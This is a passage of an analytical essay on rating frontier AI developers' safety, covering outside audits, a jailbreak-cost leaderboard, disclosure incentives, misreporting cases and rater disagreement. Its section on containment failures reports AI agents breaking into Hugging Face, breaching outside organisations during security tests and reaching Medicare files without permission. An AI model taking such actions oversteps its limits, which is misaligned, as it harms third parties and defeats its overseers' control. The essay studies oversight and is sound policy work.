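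Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, objected that OpenAI often gets to approve the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine also pointed to a footnote where OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be less extensive than the one METR proposed in October. METR had written that outside researchers should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mowshowitz is happy that the programme exists and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he agrees that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

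OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

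OpenAI has a reasonable argument for some of the restrictions. An employee may repeat a rumour or misremember a date, and accountants also ask companies to confirm important facts in writing. Apollo has the right to report a refusal, which gives OpenAI some reason to confirm awkward facts. Letting the company choose the interviewees is harder to defend. If staff started using a model before the safety team had finished testing it, the person who noticed might work in a product team and never appear on the list.

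Apollo's assessment lasts as long as an AAL-2 audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale and includes some of the same access, such as to training data. But an AAL-2 auditor would also see decision records and interview people from security, policy and product teams. As OpenAI describes the four tasks, none is to check whether the company has complied with its Preparedness Framework. Apollo's report on internal deployment will probably come closest to such a check.

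The programme is still a large improvement on OpenAI's earlier arrangements. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days on site and eventually got six. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Six people with four months should be able to read more of the evidence themselves.

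Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI had already published four areas for assessment and seven principles in September. One of the principles gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish. Brundage and colleagues also expect companies to get this chance, so it is not suspicious in itself. However, a reader of the final report would need to know whether it describes the company before or after the fixes.

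### Checks that need no permission

Outsiders can test a released model with only the access customers have. In July 2026 FAR.AI published a ranking of the safeguards on four leading models, one each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on every model and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Two models resisted everything FAR.AI tried, while attacks succeeded against the other two. The estimated cost was more than a hundred times higher for the strongest model than for the weakest.

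These results are a useful check on grades based on documents. SaferAI gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same score, 40 out of 100, for the safeguards described in their frameworks. FAR.AI tested a model from each company, and the models performed differently. SaferAI graded 2025 documents and FAR.AI tested 2026 models, so neither result disproves the other. But a reader who concluded from the identical scores that the three companies' products were equally well protected would have been badly wrong.

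FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". It acknowledges that a model that resisted these attacks might fail against others, and that FAR.AI held some attacks back. It also says the costs apply to someone using FAR.AI's own tools, and that a skilled attacker could do better.

METR has also evaluated models without permission. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* labels most of METR's listed evaluations as partnerships with the developer, but it labels the June 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models "No company involvement". A rater can use such evaluations for companies that ignore questionnaires, as DeepSeek did.

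Someone who wants checks before grades could accept a grade for a released model's safeguards right away but refuse to grade the developer's internal practice, because tests of the released model don't show what happened before release.

### What the law requires

In most places the developer still decides whether anybody checks. California's SB 53 does not require outside audits. An Illinois law will require audits from 2028. The EU's code of practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what that means in practice.

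Legislators in California have also tried to create a profession of AI auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. To encourage developers to volunteer, it would have given those with certified models a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. As introduced, neither bill would have required a frontier developer to undergo an audit.

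Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, even though he thinks the same programme breaks Altman's promise. This suggests that the accord commits companies to much less than employee-like access.

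### The case against waiting

Audits are expensive, though perhaps not for the companies in question. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. One AAL-1 audit for each of SaferAI's twelve companies would come to:

12 × $300,000 = $3.6 million

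12 × $600,000 = $7.2 million

The largest developers could pay for this easily. A nonprofit that wanted to grade all twelve without their money could not, and a small developer might also struggle.

The shortage of qualified people is a more serious obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and Brundage and colleagues say that many experts own shares in the companies they would be auditing. Excluding all of these experts might leave too few people to do the audits. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly and require others on the team to disclose theirs.

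Waiting would also leave readers without a grade for a long time. The Illinois duty is more than a year away, and an AAL-2 audit takes months even after a company agrees to it. In the meantime, customers and officials would still have to judge these companies, mainly from the companies' own descriptions. By the time an auditor finished, the company might have replaced the model.

If raters gave no grades without access, Mistral and xAI would have blanks where they now have F's. Those F's are poor measures of safety, but they embarrass companies that disclose little. A blank might mean that the company had refused an audit or that nobody had offered one. A rater could partly fix this by publishing a list of companies that refused.

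An auditor may also depend on the developer more than a desk reviewer does. SaferAI can give OpenAI a harsh score and still rate it in the next edition, because the framework is public. An embedded assessor needs OpenAI to let it back in, and may also need OpenAI's money. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits failed to prevent the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, and trace such failures to auditors who got most of their revenue from a few large clients. They draw a similar warning from Boeing's 737 MAX crashes, which followed excessive reliance on the manufacturer's own certification. If a developer controls its audit, the audit could give the developer's claims more undeserved credibility than an outsider's letter grade would, because readers expect more of an audit.

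These objections are strongest against refusing to grade anything and weaker against withholding only the grades for conduct, because nobody loses much if a rater declines to guess whether a company tested its models on time.

### Whether developers act on what outsiders find

People who want audits hope that companies will fix what auditors find. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence that they do. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations produced on frontier models from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks.

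Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly connected it with the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

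The 86% may include problems that companies fixed without announcing it or crediting the people who found them, so it doesn't measure how many problems companies ignored. Security teams often have good reasons to keep quiet about repairs. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American government institutes that led developers to fix problems before release. Casper is also one of their co-authors, and has an interest in showing that the current system is inadequate. But outsiders can't tell a quiet repair from no repair, and for most of these findings they have no public evidence of either.

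Casper and his colleagues compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that AI needs formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. OpenAI's critics have mostly argued about the first of these, access. A rater who waits for an audit before grading a company would also have to go back some months later to see whether the company had fixed what the auditor found.

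## Whether information from the rated party can be relied on

Until audits are common, raters will have to decide how much to believe of what developers tell them. Developers have a motive to present themselves well, but that alone doesn't make their information worthless. People with something to gain often tell the truth because they could be caught lying or because silence would look worse. Since the early 1980s, economists have been working out when these pressures are strong enough to make people tell the truth, and their models apply quite directly to questionnaires and safety frameworks.

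### When silence is bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), Sanford Grossman considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it to buyers. Paul Milgrom analysed a similar case in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In these models the seller can withhold information but can't lie, and sellers of bad products can't pass for average for long by keeping quiet.

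Suppose 100 developers have each measured how well their safeguards work, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. If nobody publishes, a rater's best guess for each of them is 50, so every developer with a score above 50 can improve its standing by publishing. Once they do, the rater knows that the silent developers average 25, and those with scores between 25 and 50 have a reason to publish too. The average for the remainder falls to 12.5, and this continues until only the very worst have nothing to gain from publishing. The rater can then infer that any developer still silent has a very low score. Economists call this process unravelling.

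Unravelling is the best theoretical defence of the F grades that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave to companies that told them little. But it works only if publishing has few drawbacks, outsiders can confirm what a company publishes, and the rater knows that the company has the information. A company may have good reason to withhold details of its safeguards that would help criminals get around them. It may also ignore a questionnaire because it dislikes the rater.

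Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) what happens if investors can't tell whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose 25 of the 100 developers never measured their safeguards and can't prove that they didn't. Their safeguards are as good as anyone's on average, so a rater who could identify them would guess 50. But the rater sees only that some developers are silent. Developers with low scores can now hide among those with no score at all, and in this example it pays to do so for anyone below 33.3. That is a third of the 75 developers with a score, or 25 of them, and they average 16.7. The average for all 50 silent developers is therefore:

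(25 × 50 + 25 × 16.7) ÷ 50 ≈ 33.3

A developer with a score of 40 publishes it, because the rater would otherwise assume a score of 33.3. A developer with a score of 20 does not publish it, so the rater overestimates that developer. The rater also underestimates the developers that never ran the test.

AI developers run different tests, so when a company reports no result for a test, raters often can't tell whether it skipped the test or is hiding the result. Human uplift trials, for example, measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run these trials on the flagship model the institute assessed, so a company that says nothing about uplift probably has no results to hide. Raters can make it harder to hide results by asking companies whether they ran a test as well as what they found. But a company could say it hadn't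 run the test, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise.

### Claims that nobody can check

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) covers the case where a speaker can make any claim without penalty and nobody can confirm it. How much the listener learns then depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge.

Suppose safeguards again score anywhere from 0 to 100, and a developer wants readers to think its score is 10 points higher than it is. Readers can't trust an exact number, because every developer would add 10. If readers subtracted 10, developers would add 20. Under Crawford and Sobel's standard assumptions, a developer can credibly tell readers only whether its score is above or below 30. Readers who hear "below" guess 15, and readers who hear "above" guess 65. A developer at exactly 30 would like readers to believe 40, which is 25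 points from both guesses, so it has no preference between the two messages. Developers with higher scores prefer "above", and those with lower scores prefer "below".

If developers want to add 25 points or more to their grades, readers learn nothing from what they report. This includes any company that wants the highest possible grade regardless of how good its safeguards are.

Most developers probably aren't that single-minded. Their staff don't want a catastrophe either, and a company that expects to deal with the same officials for years may want them to understand its weaknesses. But the model is still a reason for raters to be wary of fine distinctions in unverified answers. If a questionnaire asked how far a company had put its framework into practice, its staff could easily answer "mostly" instead of "partly" without feeling that they had lied.

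A company's answer is easier to believe when it hurts the company. OpenAI admitted that outside testers finished only after its staff had been using the model widely, and it had little to gain by making that up. A rater who wants more admissions like this has to be careful about how heavily to penalize them, since companies can decline to answer.

### What a high grade is worth

Exaggeration can make a high grade less reliable, as an example with invented figures shows (nobody knows the real ones). Suppose 30% of developers have strong safety practices and 90% of those earn a high grade. Suppose also that 60% of developers with weak practices earn a high grade, because they describe their practices well and nobody checks. Only about 39% of the developers with a high grade would then have strong practices.

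Out of 100 developers, 27 strong ones and 42 weak ones get high grades. The probability that a developer with a high grade has strong practices is:

27 ÷ (27 + 42) ≈ 39%

Without seeing any grade, a reader would have said 30%, so the grade has told them very little. Now suppose that checking cuts the share of weak developers with high grades from 60% to 10%. Only 7 weak developers get through:

27 ÷ (27 + 7) ≈ 79%

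Recognising more of the strong developers would help much less than catching more of the weak ones. If every strong developer earned a high grade and 60% of the weak ones still did, the probability that a developer with a high grade is strong would rise only from 39% to 42%. A rater with a limited budget should therefore spend most of it on catching companies that look better than they are.

Low grades are more informative, even without checks. In the first version of the example, 3 strong developers and 28 weak ones get low grades, so a developer with a low grade has only about a 10% chance of being strong. This assumes that strong developers make their case. If many of them don't bother to answer questionnaires, and the share of strong developers with high grades drops from 90% to 60%, then 12 strong and 28 weak developers get low grades. A developer with a low grade then has a 12 ÷ 40,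 or 30%, chance of being strong, the same as before the reader saw the grade.

The best evidence on how often organisations look better in their own figures comes from fields where somebody later found other records to compare.

### Nursing homes before and after payroll records

The US government rates nursing homes from one to five stars to help people choose between them. Until 2018, the staffing rating relied on each home's own report of its staffing in the two weeks before an inspection, and officials rarely checked these reports. In April 2018 the government began using daily payroll records instead, so reporters and researchers could compare the two sources for almost the whole industry.

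KFF Health News' *‘Like A Ghost Town’* compares staffing under the old and new methods at more than 14,000 nursing homes. Seven in ten had lower staffing under the new method, with an average decrease of 12%. Researchers at Harvard and Vanderbilt reached a similar result in *Health Affairs* in 2019, using payroll records from 15,399 homes for April 2017 to March 2018. McKnight’s *Staggering 75 of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels* reports that they found 70% of homes had reported higher staffing than their payroll records showed, and that the discrepancy was largest at for-profit homes.

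There had been signs of this for years. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Feds announce changes in nursing home rating system*, more than 80% of homes in 2012 had reported more registered nurses than their annual financial documents implied.

In Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019), David Grabowski, one of the Harvard researchers, gave two likely reasons for the gap. Payroll records are less open to exaggeration than a home's own report, and staffing was abnormally high around inspections. The payroll data show staffing rising when inspectors came and returning to normal after they left. A home could therefore report those two weeks accurately and still mislead families about the rest of the year. An AI developer could do something similar by monitoring its models more closely while outside assessors are visiting.

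An executive at an industry trade group objected that this was like comparing Fahrenheit with Celsius. Medicare warned against expecting the figures to match exactly, because the methods cover different periods and count hours differently. Payroll records may also leave out overtime by salaried staff. The researchers accepted this but noted that homes pay four out of five employees by the hour. Differences in counting probably explain part of the 12%, but they don't easily explain the rise around inspections, because that appears within the payroll data.

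KFF Health News found that many homes kept their stars after the correction, even though their recorded staffing had fallen, because Medicare compares homes with one another. A ranking stays the same if every home exaggerates by the same amount. But some homes exaggerated more than others, which put those that had reported accurately at a disadvantage. The AI Safety Index grades companies against fixed standards, so its grades could rise even if every company exaggerated equally.

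Payroll records are not independent evidence either. The HHS Office of Inspector General, which oversees the US health department's programmes, still describes them as self-reported because nursing homes submit them. They are better evidence because a home also needs them to pay its staff, so to misreport staffing it would have to falsify them every day or keep a second set. Medicare also began to penalise gaps. According to KFF Health News, in July 2018 it gave the lowest staffing rating to 1,387 of 15,616 homes, about 9%, because they had too many days without a registered nurse, sent data it couldn't verify or sent no data.

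The switch fixed only one part of the rating. Grabowski told McKnight's that most of the other quality measures, such as how many residents had pressure ulcers or pain, were still self-reported and rarely audited. He expected them to have the same bias.

### Columbia University's ranking

Columbia University tied for second place in the 2022 U.S. News & World Report ranking of American universities. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor there, wondered how it had climbed from 18th in 1988. University presidents and other senior officials determine 20% of a university's score by rating other universities. The remaining 80% comes from figures that the university collects about itself.

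*An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (Thaddeus, 2022) showed that several of the figures Columbia gave U.S. News conflicted with information it had released elsewhere. The differences always favoured Columbia.

| Measure | Reported to U.S. News | Thaddeus's figure | Share of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate classes with under 20 students | 82.5% | 62.7% to 66.9% | 8%, together with the other class sizes |
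| Undergraduate classes with 50 students or more | 8.9% | 10.6% to 12.4% | Included above |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 100% | At most 96% | 3% |
| Faculty who are full-time | 96.5% | 74.1% | 1% |

For class sizes, Thaddeus compiled a spreadsheet from Columbia's online directory, which gives the enrolment of every class. He couldn't tell which of 939 graduate-level classes had any undergraduates, so he calculated the result twice, once with all of them and once with none. The true figure should lie between the two results, and neither was close to 82.5%.

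The figure for full-time faculty was easier to check because universities also report it to the federal government. Columbia had told U.S. News that it had 173 part-time faculty outside its medical school, and had told the government that it had 1,662. By convention, a part-time teacher counts as a third of a full-time one, so the government's figures give:

1,583 ÷ (1,583 + 1,662 ÷ 3) ≈ 74.1%

U.S. News first asked Columbia to substantiate its data in March 2022, after learning of questions about it, according to I Love the Upper West Side's *Columbia University gets booted from U.S. News rankings*. At the end of June, the university announced that it would not submit data that year, explaining that a review was under way (Boyce (2022), *Provost Mary Boyce’s Statement Regarding U.S. News and World Report’s Undergraduate Survey*). It later admitted that it had used "outdated and/or incorrect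 methodologies" for class sizes and faculty degrees (Columbia University, *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets*), wording that leaves open whether anyone meant to deceive.

In September, U.S. News moved Columbia from 2nd to 18th. Columbia had sent no new data, so U.S. News used federal figures, its survey of other universities and, where it had nothing else, "assigned competitive set values". The fall should therefore not be taken as the effect of the wrong figures. The Daily Beast's *Columbia University tumbles down US News and World Reports rankings* reports that Thaddeus considered the quoted phrase a polite way of saying that U.S. News had made the values up. He found the new rank no more believable than the old one, and told Gothamist that people should ignore the rankings entirely, as quoted in Fortune's *Columbia University ranking scandal raises questions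 over sky high value* (2022).

Some of the misleading information in the ranking was accurate. Columbia's graduation rate of 96% matched what it told the government, but U.S. News's rules excluded transfer students, who made up over 30% of Columbia's new undergraduates and graduated less often. Thaddeus calculated that, for students who started in 2012–13, including transfers would lower the rate to 92% and move Columbia from 6th to 26th on that measure. An audit would have confirmed the 96% figure. Similarly, an AI developer could accurately report every test of its released models but tell the rater nothing about models that only its staff use.

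Other universities besides Columbia also appeared to go against the ranking's guidelines. All of the top ten seemed to leave graduate students out of their student-to-teacher ratios, while many less prestigious universities counted them. When a ranking's publisher doesn't check the data, honest competitors can come under pressure to do the same.

Columbia's case became famous because someone caught the misreporting, so it can't show how common misreporting is. The nursing homes are a better guide because the comparison covered almost all of them, and even there three in ten had not reported higher staffing than their payroll showed. Neither case gives a figure usable for AI developers in the probability example.

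Thaddeus could correct Columbia's self-supplied figures without inside access because Columbia had published class enrolments for its students and filed staff numbers with the government. AI developers keep comparable records, such as logs of who used a model and when, but outsiders can't see them.

### What desk reviewers saw in Anthropic's policy

Changes to a framework are the easiest thing for a desk reviewer to get right. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development on its own if the risks became too great. Under the new version, it would consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors were doing. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute noticed, and one judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They needed nobody's permission to reach this conclusion, because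 both versions were public and Anthropic's own text was the best possible evidence of what it had promised.

A reader who looked only at the grades would not have learned that Anthropic had withdrawn one of its most important promises. Anthropic got a B- for its framework, still the highest of the nine companies, and its overall grade stayed at C+ from the previous edition. These grades are defensible, because the reviewers found Anthropic's framework the most detailed and credited it with clear definitions and thresholds, a named officer responsible for the policy, and outside reviews of its risk reports. They also found similar retreats at other companies, including a provision that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

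No one can tell from the text whether Anthropic would have kept the old pledge. A company might sincerely promise to pause, then decide under pressure that pausing alone would only let a less careful developer take the lead. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from a weakening of commitments. Raters who grade promises about future models are relying on them to predict what a company will do, but even a promise that accurately reflects its intentions today can be poor evidence of what it will do in two years.

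### Containment failures after the July index

Events in the second half of 2026 tested ratings more harshly. In July, weeks after the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured security evaluations, going back to April. In August, OpenAI reportedly learned that one of its agents had gained access to Australian Medicare files in June.

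The index couldn't report events that hadn't happened or that nobody had disclosed, so a fairer test is whether those events would have surprised a careful reader of it. The reviewers did warn, in general terms, that companies had not examined the risks of internal use closely enough and that almost no company had genuinely independent reviews of its safety tests. In Existential Safety, the domain that covers how companies monitor and control their own models, no company scored above a D+.

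A reader of those comments would have known that the leading companies might not have their most capable models under control, but not which company to worry about, because the warnings applied to nearly all of them. If anything, the ranking was misleading, since Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest overall grades and OpenAI led Risk Assessment.

Part of the explanation is that none of the index's 37 indicators is specifically about whether a company isolates the systems on which it tests dangerous abilities. The closest one covers controls on models during internal use. Some of the failures also happened during the kind of testing for which companies earn credit. A company that runs many tests of its models' hacking skills deserves a better grade for risk assessment than one that runs none, but it also creates more occasions when a model might get out.

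Disclosure also matters, because the institute's new indicator on serious incidents covers only those that somebody has reported publicly. It included one at Alibaba Cloud, where an agent acted without permission, and reviewers credited the company with handling it properly. An identical incident at a company that kept quiet about it, or didn't notice it, would not have appeared.

It would be easy to draw too strong a conclusion from this. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI were the only two of the nine companies with containment failures. There are 36 ways to choose two companies from nine, so if failures were random, the chance that they would hit exactly the top two is:

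1 ÷ 36 ≈ 3%

Many researchers would call a result like that statistically significant. Taken literally, it would mean that good safety grades go with containment failures. A much more likely explanation is that these two companies have some of the most capable models, run many agents and tell the public more when something goes wrong. The calculation also treats a pattern noticed afterwards as if it had been predicted.

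Nine companies and a handful of incidents are too few to distinguish between these explanations. A proper test would need a common rule for which incidents companies disclose, and a record of how many agents each company ran and what those agents could reach. It would also need many more companies or several more years. The incidents therefore don't show that the index is useless, just as incidents at Mistral and DeepSeek wouldn't have shown that it works.

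In the Medicare case, OpenAI didn't know about the incident in June. If a rater had asked it then for a list of every incident in which an agent had gained access to outside systems, an honest answer would have left this one out. This is a version of Dye's problem in which the company itself doesn't know there is anything to disclose, so neither honesty nor a threat of punishment would have produced the right answer.

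A rater could still have learned something by asking how the company would find out, including which of an agent's actions it records, who reviews the records, and how long it took to discover past incidents. A rater can learn a good deal about a company's monitoring from a gap of about two months between an incident and its discovery. The answers would still come from the company, but they would cover routine procedures, which an assessor with access could later check.

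### Fines for false statements

The economists' models suggest that penalizing false claims would make a developer's word more reliable, even if not every claim is checked. Two laws now penalize false claims to some extent.

California's SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their own framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation. The ban isn't limited to official filings, so it could plausibly cover an answer to a rater's questionnaire. If a large developer falsely told the Future of Life Institute that it had tested every model before internal use, as its framework required, it would be taking a legal risk as well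 as a reputational one.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act is narrower in one way and much tougher in another. It lets the European Commission fine companies that supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when the Commission requests it, whether they do so intentionally or through negligence. It doesn't cover what they tell a private rater. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is:

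0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

A fine deters a company only to the extent that it expects to get caught. If a false statement has a 10% chance of being discovered, the expected fine is at most $100,000 in California and €60 million in the EU. The California amount is trivial for a company that large, though the publicity might cost it more. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers, which should raise the chance of discovery somewhat.

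In the probability example, penalties work by persuading some weak developers not to exaggerate. If they cut the share of weak developers with high grades from 60% to 40%, then 28 would have high grades instead of 42:

27 ÷ (27 + 28) ≈ 49%

That is better than 39% but well below the 79% with checking. The 40% is also invented, and nobody has yet measured how much either law changes what developers say.

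*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as an attempt to combine the two approaches. California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they hold much of the expertise, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. But the state still needs to strengthen its system for assessing models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Until it does, developers are more likely to be exposed by a former employee than by an inspector.

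Even a well-enforced ban on false statements wouldn't stop companies from withholding information. SB 53 doesn't oblige anyone to answer a rater's questions, so a company can avoid the risk of a false statement by staying silent. It can also answer vaguely, since it would be hard to prove that a company lied when it claimed to test models "at appropriate points". Lawyers who worry about fines may make questionnaire answers more accurate but less informative.

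California's ban doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so honest mistakes are mostly exempt. This is sensible, because companies would otherwise say as little as possible. But it means that a developer with poor monitoring can truthfully report no incidents, while a competitor that watches its agents closely has to choose between an embarrassing disclosure and a fine. The EU's rule on negligence could apply to a company that should have known better, but only if the Commission had asked. A law would have to require developers to look for incidents, as well as be truthful about the ones they find, to remove the advantage of not knowing.

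## How much of the grade comes from the rater

Even when a developer tells the truth, two raters can read the same documents and grade them differently. They may assess different things, use different evidence to assess the same thing, or disagree about what matters most. A rater may also have a reason to be generous or harsh because of who pays it or what it campaigns for. Research on AI ratings is too new for researchers to have measured most of these effects, but economists have studied them in other kinds of ratings.

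### Six ratings of the same companies

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared the sustainability (ESG) ratings that six agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean that two agencies' scores moved exactly in step and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99.

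To find out why the ESG agencies disagreed, Berg and his co-authors sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices and lobbying. They averaged each agency's indicators within each category, then estimated how much weight the agency gave each category. The estimated formulas reproduced the actual ratings well, so they could divide the disagreement into three parts.

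| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by lawsuits | 56% |
| Scope | One agency considers lobbying, another ignores it | 38% |
| Weight | Both consider labour practices and lobbying, but one cares more about lobbying | 6% |

The split depends on how Berg and colleagues sorted the indicators. If they had grouped only identical indicators, the agencies would have shared no categories, and all the disagreement would have counted as a difference in scope. However, the researchers got similar results with categories from an independent standards body.

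The researchers also found a halo effect. An agency that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in the others, even after the researchers accounted for differences between companies and between categories. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. An analyst who already admires a company may score it more generously in other categories.

In the AI Safety Index for December 2025, Anthropic had the best score in all six domains. It may have deserved to, but a halo effect would produce the same result. One way to check would be to compare the reviewers who graded several domains with those who graded only one, but outsiders can't do this because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential.

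Agreement between raters doesn't prove that they are right. Credit agencies agree with each other far more than ESG agencies do, but more than one credit agency was wrong about mortgage securities before 2008.

### Why more disclosure may not bring agreement

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found that ESG rating agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, although one might expect more information to bring agreement. They studied three large agencies' ratings of 5,637 companies from 2004 to 2016. The agencies also disagreed more about the same company at times when it disclosed more.

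Companies that choose to disclose more may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure, so the researchers also looked at countries and stock exchanges that made ESG disclosure compulsory at different times. After the rules took effect, disagreement about the affected companies grew relative to disagreement about companies the rules didn't cover.

Christensen and colleagues' explanation is that raters treat silence in similar ways. They assume the worst if a company says nothing about an important issue, and assume it is average for its industry if the issue is minor. But once a company publishes its injury rate, each rater has to decide whether that rate is good. Earlier studies found that disclosure reduces disagreement in credit ratings and profit forecasts, where analysts have a more settled idea of what the numbers mean.

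Christensen and colleagues also found that raters disagreed less about a company's efforts, such as whether it had a diversity policy, than about its results, such as the percentage of women it employed. A safety framework is a policy, so raters should disagree less about frameworks than about how well companies control their models.

If AI developers respond to pressure by publishing more test results, raters may disagree more about their grades. Two raters who both give an F to a company that publishes no results might disagree sharply about the results once it publishes them. Publishing would still have some value, because readers could see what the raters disagreed about.

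### Comparing two sets of grades for the same frameworks

Two sets of grades for safety frameworks were available in December 2025. The AI Safety Index graded the frameworks as one of its six domains, and *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) contained the first edition of SaferAI's percentage grades. Five companies with published frameworks appear in both.

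| Company | Index grade | Index score | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.65 | 35% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.55 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | 2.45 | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | 1.62 | 22% |
| xAI | D+ | 1.50 | 17% |

A rank correlation measures how similarly two raters order the companies. By the index's numerical scores, the only difference is that Google DeepMind and Meta swap third and fourth place. Each of the two is one place out, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2:

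1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.90

The letter grades contain ties, which this formula can't handle. The usual solution is to give tied companies their average rank, so the three with a C+ each get 2 and the two with a D+ each get 4.5. The ordinary correlation between these ranks and SaferAI's is:

5 ÷ √(7.5 × 10) ≈ 0.58

The raters' agreement appears almost complete in their scores but only moderate in their letter grades, and the difference comes entirely from rounding.

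With five companies, neither number means much. A rater who ordered the companies at random would match the other rater's order at least this closely about 4% of the time (5 of the 120 possible orders). For the letters, the figure is 20%. One reviewer could also make a noticeable difference. The published averages are consistent with six reviewers having graded this domain. If there were six, and one had graded Google DeepMind a full letter lower, its score would have dropped to 2.28, a C, and the rank correlation for the letters would have risen to 0.79.

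The two sets of grades aren't independent, either. The Future of Life Institute took its four indicators for this domain from SaferAI, although its own reviewers did the grading. Because both groups of graders used the same indicators and much the same documents, their grades would probably agree fairly well even if the indicators were badly chosen.

The rank correlation also hides how much the raters disagree about Google DeepMind. The index put it a tenth of a grade point behind OpenAI, while SaferAI put it 13 percentage points behind. The index's reviewers praised the company for adding manipulation and misalignment to the risks it covers, and for tests meant to give early warning of dangerous abilities. SaferAI also liked its coverage of known risks. It gave Google DeepMind 75% on that criterion, level with OpenAI and ahead of everyone else. But the criterion makes up only 5% of SaferAI's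 total:

0.50 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.05

The two raters seem to have seen the same strength but weighted it differently, so weights may explain more of their disagreement than the 6% found for ESG ratings.

Three more companies in the index had no framework to grade. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek still scored 0.55 each for their frameworks, and Z.ai scored 0.88, a D-. An F is worth 0 in the index, so at least one reviewer must have graded each company above an F. For Z.ai, reviewers mentioned its investment in a safety team and a commitment to share some information with regulators. Those may deserve credit, but they aren't a safety framework, and these scores depended more on how reviewers understood the task than on any document.

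SaferAI left these companies out. If it had given all three a zero, the rank correlation across eight companies would be 0.96. That would make the raters look very consistent, mostly because they agreed that some companies hadn't published anything.

The same rater can also score the same text differently. In December, Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 30% and Google DeepMind 18% for risk analysis and evaluation. In the revised edition, the scores are 27% and 21%, apparently for the same texts, which halves the gap between the companies on that dimension. Revising scores is a sign of care, but it suggests that readers should ignore differences of a few points.

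SaferAI's researchers discussed and adjusted their scores until they had few disagreements. This probably made the scores more consistent, but readers can't tell from the final scores how far apart two people would be if they graded a framework separately. SaferAI could measure that by having two teams score the same frameworks without conferring and publishing both sets of scores.

### When the weights decide who wins

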